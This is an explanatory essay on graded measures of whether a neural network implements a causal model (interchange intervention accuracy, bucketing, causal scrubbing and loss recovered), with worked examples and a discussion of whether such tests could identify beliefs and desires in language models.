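# Interchange intervention accuracy and other graded measures of whether a network implements a causal model, applied to belief and desire

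## Causal models of networks and the roles of belief and desire

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers computed from the layer before. The language models behind chatbots are large neural networks that take in text and produce more text. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input are its activations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that connect these activations, by adjusting the network's weights, the multipliers between layers, until the outputs are right. The resulting network can work very well even if nobody has a readable explanation of how.

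One way to find a causal model of a network is to guess one and test it by intervening on the network. Researchers write down a small, readable mechanism, change some of the network's activations partway through a run, and check whether the output changes as the mechanism implies. The result is usually a score between failure and perfect fit. These scores matter to philosophers because one influential view identifies a belief or a desire by its typical causes and effects, and interventions test causes and effects. Whether any score could justify calling part of a language model a belief depends on how the tests work and on what the philosophical definition requires.

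### A network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose rules are given by its weights. Beckers and Halpern noted in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that people who want an AI system explained often have a causal model of it, but one too complicated for a human to understand.

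An experimenter intervenes on a variable by overriding the rule that normally sets it, holding it at a chosen value, and letting everything downstream run as usual. Neuroscientists can rarely do this cleanly in a brain, but in a neural network an experimenter can set any activation to any number with a few lines of code.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with a small network that adds three numbers and always gets the sum right. It has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One guess about its method is that it adds the first two numbers into an intermediate sum, S1, carries the third number along separately, and then adds the two. That guess is itself a causal model. It is the high-level model, the readable one that states the hypothesis. Suppose further that L3 is where the network keeps S1. The test goes like this:

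1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the value of L3.
2. Run it on 1, 3, 5, but hold L3 at the recorded value.
3. Make the same change in the high-level model: on 1, 3, 5, replace S1 = 4 with S1 = 9. The total becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

If the network also outputs 14, that is fairly good evidence that L3 carries the intermediate sum, since the two inputs give 9 and 15 without the intervention.

"L3 carries S1" is one line of an alignment map, which states which parts of the network correspond to which variables of the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the map two parts. The first sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group for those that correspond to nothing. The second specifies, for each high-level variable's group, which activation values count as which value of that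 variable. Variables in the leftover group are unmapped components. L2 might be one if changing it never alters the sum.

### What exact abstraction demands

With an alignment map in place there are two ways to find out what an intervention does. The experimenter can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting activations into high-level terms. Or the experimenter can translate the intervention first, perform it on the high-level model, and let that run. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network if both routes end at the same values for every intervention that the map covers:

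τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H the high-level model and i an intervention on the network. Run gives the values at which all the variables settle, τ translates activations into high-level values, and ω translates interventions. When τ and ω come from a map built group by group, as above, the relation is called constructive abstraction. Because the equation covers every high-level variable, a network that reaches the right output through the wrong intermediate values does not satisfy it.

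A network can be built to meet this standard. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) construct one with thirteen variables for a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, sameness or difference. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two verdicts. In the network, two hidden neurons serve each pair. One is positive only when the first object's number is larger, and the other only when the second's is larger, so the two neurons are equal exactly when the objects match. The mapping therefore translates "these neurons are equal" into "this pair matches". Four neurons in the next layer pass the signal on but are unmapped, because the algorithm has no variables for them.

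Geiger and colleagues checked a larger version of this network in code. Three possible shapes in four positions make 81 inputs. That gives 6,561 ways to pair an input with a second one that supplies replacement values, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two such inputs. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

Geiger, Harding and Icard report, however, that a search through a network trained on the same puzzle found no groups of neurons that could directly represent the algorithm's variables. Training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons and to use each neuron for several pieces. Suppose, for example, that two neurons store two values, but in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The first neuron then holds about 0.94 of the first value plus 0.34 of the second, so overwriting it disturbs both. Rotating the coordinates back separates the values, and a rotation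 of this sort did uncover the algorithm in the trained network. But researchers then have to decide which changes of coordinates are fair.

A second obstacle is that trained networks do not compute in clearly separated steps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a language model fine-tuned on arithmetic, where one high-level model may describe what happens at a given layer on some inputs and a different one what happens on others. The paper therefore assigns different inputs to different models, which exposes a trade-off between accuracy and detail. A "trivial model" that treats the network as a black box is perfectly accurate but explains nothing, while a single detailed model for all inputs is more specific but will probably be wrong on some of them.

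An exact claim covers every intervention in its scope, so one mismatched output refutes it. It also fails if two inputs put a group of neurons in the same state but the high-level model assigns those inputs different values, because no translation of that state can be right for both. A network can fail in these ways even if it performs its task well. The Stanford AI Lab describes networks with perfect task accuracy but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions whose outcome the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an approximate version of abstraction, with a number for the degree of fit and a cutoff above which the high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction. They do not fix the cutoff. They hold that the right measure depends on the situation, and that the interpretation may have to be perfect where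 safety is at stake.

### Lewis's detective

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) uses a murder story to explain how a word can get its meaning from a causal role. A detective tells the household that X, Y and Z killed Mr Body. He says, among many other details, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room.

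The listeners have never heard these names before and know only what the story tells them about X, yet by the end they fully understand the name "X", which refers to whoever did those things. The story lays out three roles. If it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then they occupy those roles, and it follows that X is Plum. Lewis insists that the listeners deduce this from what the name means and what Plum did, rather than adopting it because it makes for a tidier theory.

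The names are dispensable, too. Write T[X, Y, Z] for the whole story, replace each name with a variable, and put "there exist" in front:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This is the story's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It states that some three people did all of this, without identifying them, and it explains the blood on the wallpaper as well as the original did. The listeners already understood the remaining words ("attic", "bomb", "billiard room"). Lewis also requires that only one trio fit the story. If it were equally true of Green, White and Scarlet, "X" would name no one, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

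Lewis then puts common-sense psychology in place of the detective's story. He proposes collecting the platitudes about the mind that everyone knows. Most have the same form: someone in certain mental states who receives certain stimuli tends to enter further mental states and behave in certain ways. Mental words are the new names, and words for stimuli and behaviour are the old vocabulary. Pain is then whatever state occupies the pain role, so if physiologists find that a certain neural state occupies it, that neural state is pain. Lewis was thinking of brains, but he allows that different organisms may have different occupants. His definition refers to a state "of whatever sort", which does not rule out a pattern of activations.

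He admits that this story of how our ancestors introduced mental words is a myth. His working hypothesis, which he says he has not tested, is that the words mean what they would have meant if the story were true. Some philosophers would reject the search for occupants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates their position with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States as a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves just as a human would. On a dispositional view, Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points whatever is inside his head, because belief consists in the pattern of behaviour. Someone who holds that view has little reason to look for a belief among a network's activations.

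### The two roles

For belief, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* sorts the platitudes by whether they concern what produces a belief, what actions it leads to, or how it interacts with other mental states. Stripped down, the role has three clauses:

- Belief responds to evidence. Seeing rain typically produces the belief that it is raining.
- Belief combines with desire to produce action. People tend to do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true.
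- Belief supports inference. Someone who believes that it is raining treats this as settled when reasoning about anything it bears on.

The desire role needs two. Desire ranks outcomes, and it selects the actions that the agent believes will bring about the higher-ranked ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and doesn't want to get wet. No behaviour follows from the belief alone, so a definition of belief by behaviour has to mention desire, and a definition of desire has to mention belief. This circularity once looked like a fatal problem. The Ramsey sentence removes it by defining all the mental terms at once, as the detective defines X, Y and Z. For Lewis, if nothing fits the theory, there are no beliefs or desires.

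He also treats belief as one state that relates a person to many propositions, much as temperature relates an object to a number. A component that registers only rain would therefore fill the role of belief for one proposition at best.

### A folk role as a high-level model

The folk role of a belief or desire, written out as a list of its causes and effects, is already most of a causal model. For example, a language model might read a weather report and a note about what a traveller wants, then decide whether to pack an umbrella and answer whether the pavements will be wet. A high-level causal model of this task has a Belief variable (rain or dry) that depends on the report and a Desire variable (keep dry or get soaked) that depends on the note. Packing depends on both variables, while the answer about pavements depends only on Belief. The hypothesis is that one group of the language model's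 activations implements Belief and another implements Desire.

In one interchange intervention, the report forecasts dry weather and the traveller wants to keep dry, but the experimenter sets the Belief component to the value it takes after a rainy report. The network should then answer that the traveller will pack an umbrella and that the pavements will be wet. For a traveller who wants to get soaked, the same intervention should change the answer about the pavements but not the answer about packing. A component that merely pushes the network towards the word "umbrella" would produce the right packing answer for the traveller who wants to keep dry, but it would also produce "umbrella" for the one who wants to get soaked, and it would not change the answer about the pavements for either. Neither intervention tests the evidence clause, because setting the component's value cuts it off from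 the report. To test that clause, the experimenter has to change the report and check whether the component changes accordingly.

The high-level model corresponds closely to the detective story. Its internal variables are like the unfamiliar names, and its inputs and outputs are like the old vocabulary. The claim that some alignment map makes the model fit the network corresponds to the Ramsey sentence, and proposing a particular alignment map corresponds to accusing Plum. Lewis's uniqueness requirement also applies. If two unrelated groups of activations fit equally well, "the belief component" fails to refer, just as "the moon of Mars" does because Mars has two moons.

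Exact abstraction is much stricter than Lewis's account, though, because it allows no exceptions. Lewis's platitudes describe what people tend to do, and he requires only that most of them hold. Human beings would fail the exact test, since people ignore evidence and forget umbrellas. We should therefore expect a partial fit even from a system that really has beliefs.

Suppose nine in ten umbrella swaps come out as predicted. The tenth might be a case of false belief, with the component in its "rain" state after a dry report. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that fits the matching algorithm almost perfectly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair. But they note that another high-level model, with that one exception written in, fits the network perfectly and leaves no error to explain. They suggest that the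 simpler model may still be the better explanation, perhaps because it predicts more, but the swaps alone cannot settle that. Lewis allows mental words to name a near-realization, a set of states that fits the theory almost exactly, but he gives no measure of how close the fit must be. This leaves open how much of a role a component must fill, and which parts of it, to count as a belief.

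## Interchange intervention accuracy: the share of swaps a hypothesis predicts

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps whose outcome the high-level model predicts. The meaning of a score depends on which swaps were tested and which of those the model failed to predict.

### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate the measure with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. Two hidden neurons stand between the inputs and the output:

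N₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

N₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if N₁ + N₂ − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four combinations of inputs. The total is 0.05 when both inputs are true and −0.45 or lower in the other three cases.

The high-level model has a variable V₁ that holds the first input and a variable V₂ that holds the second, and it outputs "true" if both are true. The alignment map pairs N₁ with V₁ and N₂ with V₂, which seems reasonable because each neuron gets most of its value from one input. A single interchange intervention then goes as follows:

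1. Run the network on the base input (0, 1). N₁ is 0.05, N₂ is 0.5 and the output is "false".
2. Run it on the source input (1, 0) and record N₁, which is 0.45.
3. Run the base input again, but hold N₁ at 0.45. N₂ stays at 0.5.
4. Read the output. The total is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false".
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model. V₁ is true on the source input and V₂ is true on the base input, so the model outputs "true".
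6. Compare the two outputs. They differ, so this swap fails.

The swap fails because each neuron also receives 0.05 from the other input. When both inputs really are true, those two small contributions bring the total above zero. The swap removes them, so the total is no longer above zero.

In the failed swap, N₁ is 0.45 and N₂ is 0.5, a combination that no input produces. The failure matters for the hypothesis, which concerns what each neuron contributes on its own, though it might not matter to someone who cares only about the network's behaviour on real inputs. Ordinary runs cannot test each neuron's separate contribution, because both neurons always respond to the same input.

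Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 16 swaps for each neuron and 32 in all. For N₁, the high-level model predicts "true" after only four of the 16:

| Source | Base | N₁ (from source) | N₂ (from base) | Total | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false | true |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false | true |
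| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false | true |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true | true |

Three of these swaps fail, two of them on exact ties that count as "false". The other 12 swaps of N₁ succeed. Swapping N₂ gives the same four totals and three more failures. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%, even though the network makes no mistakes on its task.

Geiger and colleagues also use swaps to train networks, with the high-level model's output as the target. One training update on a failed swap raises the 0.45 weight to 0.5012 and the 0.5 weight to 0.5512, and slightly adjusts the output stage. All 32 swaps then succeed, which raises IIA from 81.25% to 100%. The network's answers to the four inputs do not change, so no input-output test could distinguish the two versions.

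### The formula

The general definition comes from *Causal Abstraction*, where Geiger and colleagues state it in the notation of exact abstraction. Slightly simplified, it is:

IIA(H, L) = E_{i∼P} [ 1{ Out(τ(Run(L_i))) = Out(Run(H_ω(i))) } ]

As before, L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention. τ translates activations into high-level terms, and ω does the same for interventions. Out selects the output. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. P is a probability distribution over interventions, and E is the average under P. In the example above, P weights the 32 swaps equally.

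IIA checks only the output, unlike exact abstraction. If a high-level model has several intermediate variables in a row, a swap can set a later one to the wrong value and still count as a success, as long as the output is right.

Researchers give each copied activation the value that the high-level model assigns to the corresponding variable on the same source input, so they don't have to decode the activation. If V₁ is true on the source input, the recorded value of N₁ stands for "true". This limits the test to activations that some input produces. An arbitrary setting such as N₁ = 7 has no agreed translation, so it cannot count for or against the hypothesis.

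If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces a value with itself, so the network and the high-level model both give their ordinary outputs. On these swaps alone, IIA is the share of inputs on which the two agree, which is the network's accuracy if the high-level model solves the task correctly. In the Boolean example, these make up eight of the 32 swaps, and a network with perfect accuracy always passes them.

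A task with 1,000 inputs has a million ordered pairs for each variable, so researchers usually test a random sample instead of every pair. For a high-level model with one intermediate variable, an IIA of 100% over all pairs establishes exact abstraction, but 100% over a sample does not. Geiger and colleagues suggested in the 2022 paper that a higher IIA better justifies reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. That is reasonable for predictions about further swaps drawn in the same way, but much less safe for predictions about any particular input.

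### Three choices behind the number

IIA is one setting of a general recipe for approximate abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a score from three ingredients:

- a similarity function, which compares the network's final state, translated into high-level terms, with the high-level model's final state
- a probability distribution over the interventions
- a statistic, such as the mean, that turns the results into one number

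The number has to exceed a cutoff, written η. IIA is the mean when similarity is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise. This leaves the choice of distribution open. The definition also describes the similarity function as a kind of "distance", which is confusing because a good fit means a small distance, so the cutoff for a true distance would have to be a maximum.

Their example of a true distance compares ordinary addition with a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. 17 and 25 round down to 10 and 20, so the high-level model gives 30, but the real sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The model is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45 of the 100 possible combinations. The same pair of models therefore has a mean error of 4.5, a maximum error of 10, and an exact-match accuracy of 55%.

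The distribution matters just as much. The failures in the Boolean example all occur where the high-level model predicts "true", and only eight of the 32 swaps are like that. The rule for counting a success can vary too. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, count an ordered pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the high-level model. The network and its activations are the same in every row below:

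| How to score the Boolean network | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean over all 32 swaps | 81.25% |
| Mean over the 24 swaps between different inputs | 75% |
| Share of the 16 ordered pairs for which both neurons' swaps succeed | 62.5% |
| Mean over the eight swaps where the high-level model predicts "true" | 25% |
| Lowest similarity on any swap | 0 |

With η at 0.8, the high-level model passes in the first row and fails in all the others, so an IIA is hard to interpret without a description of the swaps. Even the first row overstates the support for the hypothesis, since a network that output "false" after every swap would score 75%. This is one reason to correct scores for chance.

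The last row corresponds to a stricter measure, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2019. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the measure takes the largest distance between the two models over all interventions and uses no probability distribution, so averaging cannot hide a rare failure. In the rounding example, it supports the guarantee that the high-level model is never off by more than ten.

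When outputs either match or don't, though, the worst case can only be pass or fail, so a network that fails one swap in a million gets the same result as one that fails them all. A random sample can't establish the worst case either, because it may miss the worst swap. Like exact abstraction, a worst-case standard would also be too strict for belief and desire, whereas an average allows for occasional failure. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) report no consensus on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation, so researchers have to defend their choice case by case.

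### What 90% can hide

Suppose a researcher tests a Belief component on 100 weather reports, asks after each swap whether the pavements will be wet, and finds an IIA of 90%. If the failures are scattered over the swaps without any pattern, almost any set of ten reports will include a failed swap, because ten reports give 90 swaps between different reports and each has a 10% chance of failing.

But the component might instead register whether the report mentions rain, while a second component detects denials such as "no rain today" and corrects the answer. The network would be right about all 100 reports, and swaps among the reports that aren't denials would all succeed. A swap from a denial into one of those reports would fail, because the signal that rain was mentioned would carry over without the correction. A swap from a rainy report into a denial would also fail, because the correction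 would cancel the rain signal. If seven of the reports are denials and half of the rest forecast rain, the IIA is again about 90%.

In the first case, the scattered failures suggest that the component encodes a noisy version of the hypothesized variable. In the second, the component tracks a word, so the high-level model has the wrong variable, even though it predicts every swap among 93 of the 100 reports. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at which pairs of inputs fail.

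### Different models for different inputs

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* addresses whether a high-level model is mostly right or could be completely misleading when 70% of swaps succeed. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction held perfectly, so a single failed swap was enough to rule out a set. The 2025 paper lets the researcher choose how much failure to tolerate.

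In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They tested seven hypotheses about what a layer stores: each number alone, the sum of each pair, or the complete sum. For each hypothesis, a training procedure searched the layer's activations for the best-fitting component. Up to layer 4, the hypotheses about single numbers fitted well. At layer 11, only the complete sum did. Between these layers, the other hypotheses had intermediate scores. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the sums of the other two pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

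To interpret the intermediate scores, the researchers drew up a graph for each hypothesis, with the 1,000 possible inputs as its points. Two inputs can swap in either direction, so the link between them gets a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. A program then collected inputs for each hypothesis, starting with those that had the best links, for as long as the average link within the set stayed above a chosen threshold. Any inputs left over went to the trivial black-box model. The share of inputs that escape the trivial model is the "strength" of the explanation:

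strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

At layer 7, combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

In a second task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate the 64 possible logical expressions with two variables, an "and" or an "or", and up to three negations. At layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than about half of the expressions with an IIA of 100%. Combining a hypothesis about the first variable after any negation with a hypothesis about one of the inputs to that step covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%. At an IIA threshold of 80%, each hypothesis alone could cover all 64 expressions. So a hypothesis that holds without exception on at most about half of the inputs can still pass an 80% cutoff on the whole task.

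These figures need some care, because the program picks inputs for their successful swaps and then scores the hypothesis on those same swaps. The score for each set also leaves out swaps between inputs in different sets. Even a poor hypothesis will usually have some small set on which it looks perfect. In the Boolean network with an IIA of 81.25%, any two of the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a failed swap between them, so the largest set without failures contains only (0, 0) and one of these three. The program also returns a list of inputs rather than a rule, so nobody can say in advance whether the hypothesis will apply to a new input.

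### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Li and colleagues add that missing rule. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis. After choosing a component to test, they link two inputs only if the swaps succeed in both directions and for every variable. They then search for large groups, or "buckets", in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The threshold is below 100% so that a few stray failures don't break up a consistent group. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary between buckets reflects some real difference between the inputs.

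Their first task was again a logic puzzle for GPT-2 small. It has three comparisons, A, B and C, each true half of the time, and the answer is "true" if A and B both hold or if C does. The researchers deliberately started with a crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and found a component in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%. The two buckets differed in a variable the hypothesis left out. "A and B" was always false in one bucket, so the answer there depended on C alone, and always true in the other. Swaps within either bucket mostly succeeded, while swaps between them often failed.

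The component evidently carried C rather than the whole answer. A component that carried exactly C would have an IIA of about 81%, close to the observed 78%. The second bucket adds little support for the original hypothesis, because when "A and B" is true the answer is "true" whatever C is, so a swap within that bucket can hardly fail.

The researchers then treated "A and B" as a separate variable, found a component for it and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. This recovered the formula "(A and B) or C" and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answers through different intermediate steps. Li and colleagues describe this as finding the hypothesis from scratch, but they had written the puzzle themselves, and one of their classifiers used the truth of A, B and C as its inputs. It is harder to tell whether the method works when nobody knows the relevant variables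 in advance.

The second task was more natural. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model works out the position of the relevant sentence and then retrieves the name from there. The researchers took 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly and swapped the whole layer 15 activation vector at the last word of the question between pairs of prompts. Only 24% of the pairs were consistent with the hypothesis in both directions.

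The bucket of successes consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one. The hypothesis mostly failed for the six sentences in the middle, as earlier researchers had found by inspecting the positions one at a time. A rule based on position alone picked out a set of new prompts with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used features of the model's own activations reached 98%. This success is stronger evidence than the one in the second logic bucket, because the bucket of successes includes several positions, and many of the swaps within it change the answer from one person to another, as the hypothesis predicts.

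In the third task, Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, had to recall facts about cities. A training procedure looked for a component that held a city's language separately from its country, continent and other attributes. On new data, the component had an IIA of 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. But the search for buckets found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the component separates a few large groups of languages and doesn't represent language in general.

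Even that may overstate the component's role. If both cities are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts "English" before and after the swap, so a component with no influence on language would also pass the test. The 98% here is therefore far weaker evidence than the 98% for sentence positions. For the same reason, a bucket in which every weather report forecasts rain would not show that a component occupies the belief role. The bucket needs reports that disagree, so that a successful swap has to change the answer.

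Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. They warn that when several variables interact, the errors may add up until no large bucket has a high IIA. This warning applies to a hypothesis about belief, which needs at least one more variable, for desire.

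## Causal scrubbing: how much performance survives resampling

A hypothesis with several variables can fail where they interact, even if each variable passes its own test. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore presents a method that tests the whole hypothesis at once and gives it a single score. Redwood wanted a standard check to replace the ad hoc ones interpretability researchers were using. The method replaces activations throughout a network wherever the hypothesis implies that this should not hurt performance, then measures how much performance remains.

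### The algorithm

A hypothesis has three parts, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work, write as h = (G, I, c):

- G is the network, drawn as a graph in which arrows show which components feed into which.
- I is the high-level model, drawn in the same way.
- c is the alignment map, which pairs each variable in I with a component in G. Every arrow in I needs a counterpart in G.

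Causal scrubbing sorts inputs by the value they give a variable, so it can be used even though the alignment map doesn't specify which activations stand for which values. If two inputs give a variable the same value, the hypothesis implies that their activations at the matching component are interchangeable.

Redwood Research's example is a network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether A or B succeeded. Another component, C, also feeds into D but is unmapped. One scrubbed run might go like this:

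1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 2, 7), and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the output, which depends on D. At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so any other input with this property should serve equally well. Draw (1, 8, 4).
3. Move back to A and B. In (1, 8, 4) only the second number is above 3. For A, draw an input whose first number is also 3 or less, such as (0, 9, 1). For B, draw one whose second number is also above 3, such as (7, 6, 3).
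4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 0 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping the 6.
5. Take C's activation from a random input.
6. Run D on these activations and compare the output with the correct answer for (5, 2, 7).

In the reference input, A's check succeeds and B's fails, but the scrubbed run reverses this. The hypothesis allows this because D should respond only to whether at least one check succeeded. The experimenter averages the results over many such runs. Every replacement should leave performance intact, whereas an interchange intervention should often change the answer.

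To test the umbrella hypothesis, causal scrubbing could replace the Belief component's activation with one from any other report with the same forecast, and the Desire component's activation with one from any note with the same wish. It would replace activations the hypothesis doesn't map with ones from random prompts. If the network also relied on the report's wording, its performance would probably drop.

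Earlier researchers often tested whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this tests the behavior of a slightly different network. Suppose a network normally relies on module M2 but learned during training to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a normal activation from a different input, which doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

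Causal scrubbing can only use inputs in the dataset, so it cannot test a claim about a property that just one input has. In the worst case, the computation also grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because scrubbing follows each path through the graph separately.

### Loss recovered

The usual measure of performance is loss, which is low when a network gives the correct answer a high probability and rises steeply when it is confidently wrong. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the researchers place the scrubbed network's loss on a scale between two reference points:

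loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original, which marks 100%, is the average loss of the intact network. L_random, which marks 0%, is the loss after the experimenter shuffles the network's outputs so that each is scored against the correct answer to some other input. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and according to the appendix it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

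The 0% baseline, set by shuffling the network's outputs, has a higher loss than guessing based only on how common each answer is, because shuffled outputs keep all of the network's confidence. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses. If its outputs were unrelated to its inputs, shuffling them would not change the loss.

A hypothesis that allows no replacements also scores 100%, because scrubbing then leaves the network unchanged. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis allows many replacements.

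### The bracket classifier

In one case study, the researchers tested a three-layer network that reads up to 40 brackets and decides whether they balance, as they do in (()) but not in)(. It was right 99.99% of the time. The hypothesis made three claims about its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a sequence:

1. Two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones. A third checks that the nesting depth never drops below zero.
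2. The first two heads read their information at the first bracket, where an earlier head has recorded the share of opening brackets.
3. The third head relies on a separate check of the nesting depth at each position.

Scrubbing recovered 88% of the loss for claims 1 and 2, 84% for claims 1 and 3, and 72% for all three together. The decline was expected, because more specific claims permit more replacements. When all three claims were tested together, a single run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. Redwood Research called the claims reasonably but not completely accurate.

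The researchers later pointed out that the 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a constant guess. Only 26% of the strings balance, and a guesser who gives every string a 26% chance of balancing has a loss of 0.573. Putting that guess on the same scale shows how generous the scale is:

| Tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
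| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A guess that ignores the brackets would score 87%, so most of the range between 0% and 100% measures the loss from confident wrong answers. Shuffling makes the network wrong on 39% of strings, so each wrong answer adds about 11 to the total loss. A wrong answer adds that much when the network gives the correct answer a probability of roughly one in 60,000.

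The researchers nevertheless defended the 72% as meaningful. Scrubbing keeps the network's extreme confidence, so each mistake still incurs a large loss. They expected the scrubbed network to do much better than the constant guess if they trained a simple correction to make its outputs less confident. The accuracy figures give them some support, since the scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings and the constant guess on only 74%. But a co-author replied that they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such numbers without much more justification. The constant guess at least belongs in the results table, and the researchers agreed they should have included it.

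Small errors in a hypothesis were also hard to spot. An earlier version of claim 1 left out the check for an opening bracket at the start and still scored 88%. The researchers remarked that they would not have noticed the omission from this score alone. Scrubbing barely lowers the score when a hypothesis uses a wrong variable that nearly always agrees with the right one. A component that only registers mentions of rain could therefore pass here too, if few of the weather reports are denials.

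One change to claim 3 raised the score from 77% to 84%, but for a bad reason. The third head reacts to any sign of imbalance at any position, so a single stray signal from a resampled string can flip the answer. The change split the activation at each position into parts and drew the parts from different strings. A more specific hypothesis should not score higher than a less specific one that it includes. The researchers concluded that mixing the parts had diluted the stray signals, and they rejected the improvement.

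### Induction heads

The second case study, in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examined a small language model with two layers of attention heads. Some heads in the second layer, called induction heads, help the model repeat sequences. The model reads text in pieces called tokens. "Dursley", for example, consists of " D", "urs" and "ley". If "Dursley" has already appeared in a text and the model has just read "Durs", the induction heads raise the probability of "ley".

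According to the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to an earlier token that followed "urs", here "ley", and copies it. Under the naive hypothesis, each of the induction head's three inputs has a single source. The query, which determines what the head searches for, depends only on the current token. The key, which determines whether an earlier token matches, depends only on the head that records the previous token. The value, which the head copies, depends only on the token it has found.

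In this study, the researchers set the 0% point by running the induction heads on an unrelated text and the rest of the model on the correct one, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Loss recovered is the share of this 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovers. This baseline is much more demanding than the shuffled outputs used for brackets, because the rest of the model still works, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

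Testing the three inputs separately recovered 51% for the query, 79% for the key and 90% for the value. Testing them together recovered only 35%, a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Naive | 35% |
| Includes the average influence of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Lets the induction heads use the last three tokens to find a match | 76% |
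| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 91% |
| Scrubs these heads again, but treats three of them as looking only at the current token when forming the query | 86% |
| Adds rules for quotation marks and other exceptions | 89% |

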